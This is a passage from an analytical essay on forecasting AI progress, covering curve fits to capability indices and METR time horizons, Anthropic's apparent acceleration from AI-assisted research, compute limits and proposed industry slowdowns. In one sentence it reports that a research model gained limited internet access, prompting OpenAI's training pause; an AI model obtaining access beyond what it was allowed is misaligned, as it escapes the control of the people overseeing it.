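| Reasoning split | two separate lines | reasoning models can have a different level and slope |
| Line with an optional bend | one or two segments, chosen by BIC | constant, or changing once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) | speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | speeds up steadily |
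| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | proportional speed-up |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted these to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on the revised tasks, an index of mathematical ability, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It built the maths index from results on individual questions in several benchmarks, using the same kind of S-shaped formula as the ECI but giving each question its own difficulty.

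Epoch AI compared the curves using *expanding-window cross-validation*, which imitates forecasting. For the ECI, it first fitted every curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured each curve's error in predicting later models. Then it added the next model, fitted the curves again and repeated the process until the data ran out. A curve with many parameters gains nothing by following old data closely, so the method needs no separate penalty for extra parameters. Epoch AI measured the errors over several periods, from the next model alone to the following 12 months, and decided beforehand to use six months as the main test.

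It also prepared each dataset in four ways. One kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third recorded the best score available on each day, and the fourth drew straight lines between records, so that a busier release schedule wouldn't look like faster progress. Daily scores can also show a stall, which a list of records misses because it only changes when a model sets a new one. In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, no model had beaten the score of Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. The trend line had risen by about three points since then, but a fit to the records alone didn't reflect the pause.

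Three of the four indicators showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Splitting the models into reasoning and non-reasoning gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The main conclusions were the same however the data were prepared.

The split's lead was not decisive, however. Epoch AI removed one observation at a time (or, for daily data, a block of 10%) and checked whether another curve ranked first. On any single indicator, several accelerating curves did about as well as the split, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The split also benefited from hindsight. By 2026 everyone knew that reasoning models had done well, but a forecaster in the summer of 2024 would not have thought to fit a separate line to them and would have had no data to do so.

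The three indicators are not independent. They cover many of the same models, and the original version of the ECI already included the main benchmarks in the maths index. All three also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not been training their models for those conditions. Progress on this benchmark may really not have sped up, even though it did elsewhere. But the series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would be easy to miss.

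### Two accounts of 2024

Epoch AI has described the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in two ways. The first has the slope changing from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024. The second, updated with data up to September 2026, splits the record scores by type of model. The ten non-reasoning records rise by 6 points a year, and the 13 reasoning records, which start in September 2024, rise by 14.

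Much of the five-month difference in dates comes from the shape of the curves, so the April 2024 date doesn't necessarily contradict the fact that there were no reasoning models then. On 12 September 2024, the non-reasoning line is at 132.6 and the reasoning line is at 137.3, a jump of 4.7 points that is equivalent to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. A bent line can't jump, so it has to steepen earlier to be high enough by the autumn. If extended backwards, the two separate lines would meet in early February 2024, well inside the range of breakpoints that Epoch AI found by resampling.

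The scores of the non-reasoning models suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Their highest score rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose by 10 points in under 11 months, to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. This looks a lot like progress sped up in the spring of 2024 even among these models. The evidence is thin, because GPT-4's interval runs from 121 to 130, and if its true score was near the bottom of that range, there was no flat year. Still, it is a reason not to assume that each type of model has a single fixed rate of progress.

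The choice between the two accounts makes little difference to a projection over the next couple of years. One example is a target of 190, which exceeds GPT-5's score by twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The trend stood at about 162 in June 2026. At 15.5 points a year, the index would reach 190 at the end of March 2028, and at 14.2 (the unrounded slope of the reasoning line) it would get there at the end of May. Ignoring the break makes a bigger difference. The record rose by an average of 11.2 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, and at that pace the index would not reach 190 until December 2028.

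The accounts differ more in what they imply about the next change. A forecaster who uses the April bend has a faster line and no reason to expect it to end. One who uses the split thinks the current rate depends on a particular way of building models, so a new method could bring another jump and another slope, and progress could slow if the current method runs out of improvements. The split also leaves the jump out of the slope, which is safer if the jump happened only once. The bent line spreads the jump over the later years, which may partly explain why its later slope is steeper.

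Splitting models into reasoning and non-reasoning will become less useful over time. Epoch AI treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so there will be no new non-reasoning records. From March 2025 onwards, the split works like a single trend line that started in September 2024, and it can't by itself reveal a second change in the rate of progress.

### How soon a speed-up would show

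Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test how quickly this kind of analysis could detect a new acceleration. They simulated ten years of AI models whose capability rose by 0.55 units a year, as in the real data, and then rose faster, for instance from the start of 2027. Benchmarks became harder at a constant rate throughout. A typical run had 600 models and 30 benchmarks, and each model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers then estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passed a threshold.

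With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate of progress two to three months after it began. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and a fourfold speed-up took nearly as long to detect as a doubling.

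The method also raises many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated series with no acceleration, it reported one in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, every 100 cases would produce 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones, so an alarm would raise that probability to only about 40%. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it as a prompt for further investigation.

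The 13 reasoning records in the real series arrived over 21 months, so two or three months contain only one or two new points. Those points are also noisy. The paper gives 0.05 units as an example of the noise in its simulations, or about one point on the published ECI scale, but the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166.

When Ho and colleagues ran the procedure on real scores, they found a break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio of the two slopes is 1.95, just below their threshold of 2, so under their rule the best-known acceleration in recent AI progress would not have counted as one.

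### A break that rested on one model

Anthropic adopted this method in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on capabilities and risks published with the model. Anthropic calculated its own version of the index, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then fitted a bent line to the scores of its own frontier models. It tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three frontier models before Mythos Preview, rather than searching for the best one.

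The results depended heavily on the choice of breakpoint. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. Only the second ratio exceeds the doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic's scaling policy treats as a warning sign if AI caused it.

The larger figure comes from a single model. The only model in the later segment after Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Because the two are only two months apart, an error of one point in the second measurement changes the slope between them by 6 points a year. In June, Anthropic gave the best version of Mythos Preview a 95% interval of 156 to 163, and that uncertainty alone changes the slope by up to about 40 points a year. The slope would also have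 been about half as steep if Anthropic had announced the same model two months later.

Anthropic cautioned that few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, that another reasonable selection of benchmarks could change the score, and that it didn't know whether later models would continue the trend. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend when it was released. This is a good guard against false alarms, though the system card doesn't report how often they occurred.

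The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came nine days later. Anthropic fitted a line to its frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the normal scatter, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview owed its lead to its larger size, and added that Anthropic had probably tested it after a longer delay than other models. Opus 4.7's score was the most useful new evidence, but it did not change the estimated slope ratio, because it was below Mythos Preview's and so never entered the frontier series.

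In June, Claude Mythos 5 became the first model to extend Anthropic's frontier after the apparent break. Anthropic reasoned that if gains were speeding up further gains, Mythos 5 should be further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview had been. It was above the line by a similar amount, so Anthropic concluded that its models were following the same trend as before, "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump". The evidence now looked like a level shift that put Anthropic about five months ahead of its old line without changing the slope.

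The scores support that reading, with some room for doubt. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, 2.4 points more than the best version of Mythos Preview two months earlier. For those two months, the old slope predicts a gain of 2.3 points, the slope of 28.8 predicts 5.0, and the slope of 67.4 predicts 11.6. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true gain could be anywhere between a loss of about 3 points and a gain of about 8. That range excludes the steepest slope's prediction but includes the other two, so one more model is not enough to distinguish the old slope from the slope of 28.8.

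In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, becoming the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic did not interpret this as another change of slope, since the score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's, but it called the evidence inconclusive. The result does weaken the idea that only the largest models had risen above the old trend. METR did not find a lasting speed-up at Anthropic until November.

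## Asking what drives the trend and whether it will last

A statistical test can show that an indicator has begun to rise faster, but not whether the faster rise will last until the target date, which depends on its causes. AI systems improve because companies train them with more computing power, find better training methods, apply those methods on a larger scale and, increasingly, let AI systems do part of the research. A fitted slope combines the effects of these causes. One of them can fade while the others continue, and this can't be predicted from the series alone.

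### The slope as a sum

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, split the growth of METR's time horizon into two parts. One is training computation, C. The other is a multiplier, A, for better algorithms, which let a company get more out of the same computation. If the horizon is a power of A × C, then

growth of horizon = γ · (growth of C + growth of A)

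With growth measured in doublings per year, γ is the number of times the horizon doubles for each doubling of A × C.

The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of γ. Whitfill and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, or 1.8 doublings. They also found that OpenAI's computing power for research and training had grown at nearly the same rate as the horizon. At METR's original seven-month doubling time, that is about 1.7 doublings a year, so γ is 1.7 / (1.7 + 1.8), or about 0.49. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the horizon would grow by 0.49 × 1.8 = 0.88 doublings a year. Its doubling time would rise from seven months to almost 14.

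Algorithms might not keep improving as before, though, because researchers find better ones by running experiments, and experiments need computing power too. Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the computing power that goes into experiments, k is a constant, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms as k · E^λ / A^β. More experiments push this rate up, and past progress drags it down because the easy ideas have gone. The rate is steady only when the two effects cancel, which happens when

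growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of E

On this account, halving the growth of computing power eventually halves algorithmic progress too, so the horizon grows half as fast. If computing power stopped growing altogether, the doubling time would lengthen to 14 months and then lengthen further.

A term can also depend on the indicator itself, and then the trend bends upwards. Suppose a capability index rises by 14 points a year, 7 from computing power and 7 from research, and AI help doubles the research part each time the index gains 14 points. If x is the number of points gained so far, then

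dx/dt = 7 + 7 · 2^(x/14)

The first 14 points take 10 months on the curve, instead of 12 on a straight line. The next 14 take a little over six months, and the 14 after that take less than four. The formula becomes infinite after exactly two years, by which time the straight line would have gained 28 points. Yet at ten months the curve is only about 2 points above the line, less than the uncertainty in a single frontier model's score.

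Real progress would hit some limit before then, and the equation for ideas contains one. If AI systems supplied all the research effort, and that effort grew in proportion to A, the growth rate of algorithms would become k · A^(λ−β). As A grows, this rate keeps rising if λ is larger than β and gradually falls if λ is smaller. Whitfill and colleagues rule out the first case by assuming that computing power is the only input to research.

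### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on which terms are growing comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from mid-August to late October 2026. According to METR's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, records of algorithmic efficiency, figures on training computation, headcounts, staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key employees. METR staff also met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers METR considered best informed on the question. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

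METR estimated that AECI scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The three unreleased models in the series finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. METR's overall judgment, which also drew on evidence it couldn't publish, was that there had been a roughly twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

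METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more computing power every year, but that steady growth already contributed to the old slope, and computing power could make the line steeper only if its growth sped up. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted.

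METR's best guess was that AI help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026. If the rate is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so without AI help Anthropic would be progressing at roughly 1.2 times its old pace. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, when the line first steepened. This is compatible with what Anthropic wrote about Claude Mythos Preview in April, that the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance.

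The speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which is part of the case for attributing it to AI. Anthropic's own figures also show that the share of the company's research Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August. Neither point could establish a figure as exact as METR's 80%, and Anthropic's redactions cover most of METR's reasoning for it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

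Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR had compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has since declared in a stock-market filing that it has passed its own threshold of two years' progress in one year, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

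METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, which may be its most important finding for a projection. But it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as more detailed information came in, and it says it isn't confident in the current one. A forecaster can reasonably use the faster rate for a target date in 2027, but METR's evidence doesn't justify using either that rate or the old one for 2030.

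### A jump inside the slope

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, Rodriguez reports, progress is only about 1.4 times the old rate.

Todd had suggested something similar in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, soon after Mythos Preview appeared. The model cost about five times as much as its predecessor, so it was perhaps five times as large. If training computation also rose fivefold, Anthropic would have fit about 16 months of growth, at 1.7 doublings a year, into one step. Todd pointed out that such a step brings future capabilities forward, and a company can't keep taking steps of that size.

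A target that is two years away at the old rate is 17 months away at Ord's rate and just under 13 months away at METR's. Ord's reading therefore still implies a large acceleration, and it puts the date less than five months later than METR's does.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were the main evidence Anthropic left unredacted, but not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR had also seen the figures on training computation. This is a good reason to think METR considered the objection, but outsiders can't judge how well METR answered it. Based on the published scores alone, 1.4 remains a real possibility.

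The scores also cover only work that is easy to grade. METR noted that AI systems' scores on mathematics benchmarks had not started rising much faster, even while AI was helping to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. So the index can fail to show an acceleration as well as exaggerate one.

### Experiments need researchers and computers

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computation, but companies also use a lot of computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the computing power used for testing accounts for much of the acceleration METR credits to AI. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli, an economist, had checked the main finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced.

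His argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 · R^0.45

L is research labour, whether from people or AI systems, and R is the computing power that runs their experiments. Researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work, and more of it is useful only if they have ideas worth testing. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. Tadepalli estimates that counting this extra computing power separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. For example, splitting METR's 80% between AI and the extra computing power in the ratio 55 to 45 leaves 44% for AI.

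In the formula, software progress doubles if L rises 3.5-fold while R stays fixed, or if L and R both double. An outsider who sees only that progress has doubled therefore can't tell whether AI has multiplied research labour by 3.5 or by 2.

Even with full data, there would be no single correct figure for AI's share of the gain. If both inputs double, the rate of progress also doubles. Without the AI help, it would be 2^0.45, or 1.37, times the old rate, so AI is responsible for 63% of the gain. Without the extra computing power, it would be 1.46 times the old rate, so computing power is responsible for 54%. The shares add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more useful. And if Anthropic bought the computing power only because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither, so AI is responsible for the whole gain.

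Tadepalli's distinction is still useful for forecasting, because the two inputs can stop growing for different reasons. AI labour keeps growing if the models keep improving, whereas computing power depends on money, chips and electricity. Tadepalli concludes that his result supports regulation that restricts computing power for research. His result also means that a shortage of computing power would slow progress more than one would expect from METR's 80%. His argument is weakest where he infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, because the public can't see the company's actual figures, which METR saw.

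The same formula can be used to check some surprising reports from Anthropic's staff. In informal polls and interviews, users of the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, the figure was about half that. Multiplying labour by 12 with R fixed would make software progress 3.9 times as fast. If software was responsible for half of the old slope, as in the estimate of γ above, overall progress would be about 2.5 times as fast. With a sixfold productivity gain, it would be about 1.8 times as fast. Both results fall within METR's interval, which makes the reported gains more plausible than they first seem.

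These answers may still be inaccurate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier called for a third party to run the surveys, preferably with employees who understand exactly what each productivity question means. METR's interviews partly met this request, but METR says the answers are hard to interpret.

Counting code doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, under every economic model he tried. Writing code is only part of research, so an eightfold increase in code raises total output by much less than eightfold. For example, if output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives twice the output. But Kwa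 assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, which is doubtful for code that AI systems write, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

### Growth from a small base

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a version of METR's original time-horizon paper, expected limits on computing power to slow the trend somewhat, and AI to automate a substantial part of research once horizons reached tens of hours. The second expectation has held up fairly well, since AI became the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up in the year when measured horizons passed 16 hours. However, Anthropic staff told METR that AI was still mostly assisting people rather than working autonomously.

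One argument for a slowdown concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies use it to train reasoning models, whose arrival in 2024 coincided with faster progress on most of the indicators Epoch AI examined. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's revised tasks, calculates that the horizon had been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning is a sizable part of companies' spending on computation.

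Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's training computation and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows 3.3-fold. Its share roughly triples each year, from 1% to 3%, 9%, 28% and 84%. Within another few months it would need more than the whole budget, so from then on it can't grow faster than the total. This slowdown happens even if the company still has ideas and hasn't cut its spending, because the extra growth came from shifting computation away from other kinds of training, and there is none left to shift.

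A slowdown in the trend matters more the further away the target is. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon grows tenfold a year, it reaches a month of work, or 167 hours, at the end of March 2027. If growth drops to threefold a year on 1 January 2027, it reaches a month in early July, three months later. For ten years of work, the same slowdown moves the date from spring 2029 to late 2031.

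By the autumn of 2026, the slowdown had not appeared in METR's evidence from Anthropic, which included data on reinforcement learning and still showed progress speeding up. This rules out a general return to the old pace in 2026, at least at one leading company. It doesn't refute the argument about budgets, because AI help with research could have made up for a shrinking contribution from reinforcement learning.

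### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's computing power for research and training from 2018 to 2025, then used the company's own spending forecasts to extend the estimate to 2030. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at the historical rate, and that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 level. On these assumptions, OpenAI's computing power follows its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly after that.

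To turn this into a forecast of the time horizon, they used a simple proportion:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) · future compute growth

A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend predicts.

The second delay is longer because the 80% target is further away when the slowdown begins. The 80% horizon is about 2.3 doublings behind the 50% horizon, or 16 months at METR's original pace. If growth falls to a third of its old rate in 2028, a target that was then two years away takes six years, a delay of four. A target 16 months beyond that takes ten years instead of 3.3, a delay of nearly seven. These rough numbers are close to the paper's results. A modest difference in the target can therefore add years to the delay caused by the same slowdown.

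The researchers also checked whether the horizon is a power of training computation. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of several sizes trained with much the same methods. Algorithms barely differ within a family, so if the horizon is a power of computation, plotting the two on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for each family. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single shared slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points. This rose to 95% after a correction for models that had too little or too much training data for their size.

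This is decent support for one step in the argument, but the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers had to infer most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The test also does not address the more doubtful assumption, that algorithmic progress depends only on computing power. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, and say their forecast would no longer hold if AI systems began to drive research by themselves.

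The forecast's dates are already outdated because they start from a seven-month doubling time. At the more recent 131 days, the 50% horizon would reach a month of work in September 2027, before growth in OpenAI's computing power is due to slow, so the slowdown would not delay it. METR's finding about AI labour at Anthropic also suggests that the model leaves out an input. The proportion is still useful for targets in the 2030s because using it requires an estimate of how much computing power companies will have by then, whereas forecasters who extend the straight line on METR's chart implicitly assume that growth in computing power will never slow.

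### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments can also change the trend deliberately. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump disagreed.

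OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. A pause like this delays a trend without changing its slope. If the horizon doubles every 131 days and all progress stops for 11 days, the horizon ends up about 6% lower than it would have been, and every later milestone arrives 11 days late. No existing test could detect a difference that small. The new rules could matter more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. If these reviews lengthen the gap between finishing a model and releasing it, progress measured on public models will appear to slow while progress inside the company continues as before.

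At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. As a yardstick they suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is precise and easy to compute, and it doesn't saturate as quickly as a set of tasks.

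Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection follows from the sum at the start of this section. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company at the limit could stop improving its models' text prediction and spend the money on reinforcement learning instead, so their perplexity would stay flat while their time horizons kept rising.

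A forecaster would then get the date wrong by using the past relationship between perplexity and time horizon to estimate how long a cap on one would hold back the other. The two improved together before the limit because nobody had a reason to break that relationship, and the limit would create one. The economist Charles Goodhart made the same point about monetary policy in 1975, when he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control.

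Companies' own targets also affect the trend. OpenAI's promise of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 gave it a reason to move people and computing power towards that goal, so progress on it may now be faster than the trend before the promise. A forecast of danger can have the opposite effect if it persuades companies to slow down. The latest forecast from Lifland and colleagues allows for this by assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress, which is clearer than giving a single date that combines the speed of the technology with the chance of a political decision.

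Explaining a trend can also change it. If McCandlish is right that the details of Anthropic's speed-up would help other companies go faster, publishing the evidence forecasters most need would make their forecasts out of date.

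## Turning the fit into a probability of meeting the date

A fitted curve gives a single date for reaching the target, but planners also need to know how likely real systems are to reach it in time. The quickest check is to compare the indicator's growth rate so far with the rate needed to meet the deadline.

### The required rate

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, runs this check on policy goals such as halving road deaths between 2019 and 2030. In *Sustainable development in the European Union* (2026), it assessed 27 of these goals using the formula

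required growth = (target / starting value)^(1 / years from start to target date) − 1

Halving road deaths in 11 years requires a fall of 6.1% a year. Eurostat calculates the observed annual rate of change in the same way, from the first and last years of data, then divides it by the required rate. A goal is on track if the ratio is at least 95%. A ratio between 60% and 95% counts as moderate progress, and anything lower counts as insufficient progress or movement in the wrong direction. Eurostat does this for both the past five years and the past 15, because a long-term trend may have changed direction.

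Eurostat calculates the required growth rate from the start of the period, so the rate doesn't rise when an indicator falls behind. An indicator that grows at 60% of the required rate for the first half of the period must grow at about 140% of it in the second half to meet the target, yet Eurostat would still call its progress moderate. The formula also uses data from only two years, so one unusual year can change the result. This is why Eurostat starts some of its five-year comparisons in 2019 instead of 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

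A forecaster can avoid the first problem by starting from the latest measurement. For example, METR measured a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025. To reach a target of 167 hours by 31 December 2027, the horizon has to double 4.97 times in 767 days, or once every 154 days. METR's revised measurements give three doubling times, depending on where the series starts.

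| Series starts in | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours | Observed rate / required rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | 79% |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | 118% |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | 173% |

The last column counts growth in doublings. Eurostat's formula uses percentage growth per year, which turns the 79% in the first row into 64%. The UN Statistics Division's *Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (2026) describes a version that projects the indicator to the target date and compares the expected rise with the required one. At 196 days per doubling, the horizon would be 80 hours at the end of 2027, so this ratio would be 46%. Eurostat would call the progress in that row moderate, and the UN would call it marginal. The three ratios are nearly equal for an indicator that changes by a few percent a year, but not for one that multiplies several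 times over. Counting in doublings is best here because the ratio then shows how much faster progress would have to be.

The required-rate test gives a yes or a no, but here the answer is uncertain even if the series from 2023 is the right one to use. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which includes the required 154.

### Adding the uncertainties

At 131 days per doubling, the horizon doubles 5.85 times by the target date. The target requires only 4.97 doublings, which leaves a margin of 0.89. The probability of meeting the target is the probability that the errors don't use up this margin. The table adds the errors one at a time, assuming they are independent and normally distributed on the logarithmic scale.

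| Uncertainty included | Total standard deviation, in doublings | Probability of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 0.54 | 95% |
| Starting level and slope | 0.81 | 86% |
| Starting level, slope and scatter | 1.01 | 81% |

The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The horizon reaches the target in early April 2027 if the true figure is 729, and on 3 January 2028, three days late, if it is 170. The interval spans 2.1 doublings and is about 3.9 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is 0.54 doublings.

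Uncertainty about the slope matters more the further ahead the target is. By the end of 2027, a doubling time of 107 days gives 7.2 doublings and one of 161 days gives 4.8, so the standard deviation is 0.61 doublings. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.81 for level and slope together. Over three years, uncertainty about the slope can outweigh all other sources of error. Ho and colleagues converted their capability projection for October 2028 into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their uncertainty about the slope alone is enough to produce that elevenfold range.

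Assuming independence understates the uncertainty. If METR overestimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, both the last point in the series and the slope of the fitted line are too high. In the worst case, the two standard deviations add up to 1.15, and the probability falls from 86% to 78%. METR's intervals also leave out errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

Even a forecaster who knew the line exactly couldn't be sure where the next model would fall. Hjort (2026), in *The stochastic view used in climate sciences*, illustrates the difference with October temperatures near Oslo. The average October temperature in 2050 is much easier to predict than the temperature of October 2050 itself. With n past measurements and a scatter of σ around the line, the variances at time t are

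for the line: σ² · (1/n + (t − t̄)² / M)

for a new measurement: σ² · (1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / M)

Here t̄ is the average date of the past measurements and M is the sum of their squared distances from it. More data shrinks the other terms, but the 1 in the second formula stays. For AI models, 0.6 doublings is a plausible scatter. Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, at about 16, were each roughly that far above the 131-day line.

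### Why the interval for the date is lopsided

Planners often want a range of dates instead of a probability. If the line is y = a + bt and the target level is y*, the line reaches the target at

t* = (y* − a) / b

Because b is in the denominator, overestimating the slope causes a larger error in the date than underestimating it by the same amount. The horizon doubles about 2.8 times a year, so it reaches the target 1.8 years after the starting date. One more doubling a year would bring that date forward by less than six months, one fewer would delay it by a year, and with no growth the horizon would never reach the target.

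The British statistician Edgar Fieller worked out how to calculate an interval for a ratio like this one. Instead of estimating the error in t* directly, the forecaster goes through the possible dates and keeps those on which the line could plausibly be at the target level:

(y* − a − bt)² ≤ 1.96² · (s_a² + t² · s_b²)

Here s_a and s_b are the standard errors of the level and the slope, again assumed to be independent. For the 167-hour target, this gives a 95% interval from late March 2027 to the second half of April 2028. It starts about 170 days before the central date and ends about 227 days after it.

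The imbalance gets much worse when the slope is uncertain. Hjort estimated when the average October temperature near Oslo will be 1.5°C above its twentieth-century mean. The central estimate was 2056, but the 90% interval ran from 2024 to 2139. January temperatures have been rising less clearly, and every interval above 86.4% confidence included the possibility that they never reach the threshold. Hjort warns against the usual shortcut, the delta method, when the slope is small. It treats the estimated date as roughly normal, so its interval is symmetric and understates how late the date could be. This does little harm with METR's slope, which is about ten times its standard error, but it would do more with a safety indicator that has barely begun to improve.

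Fieller's interval also assumes that the line is straight. Toxicologists face the same problem when they estimate the dose at which a harm reaches a set level, and they often use a fitted curve instead of a line. *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?* (2026) points out that existing methods have no standard way to compare the straight-line answer with the curved one. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the curve reaches the 167-hour target in mid-May 2027, well inside the interval.

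### Errors that accumulate

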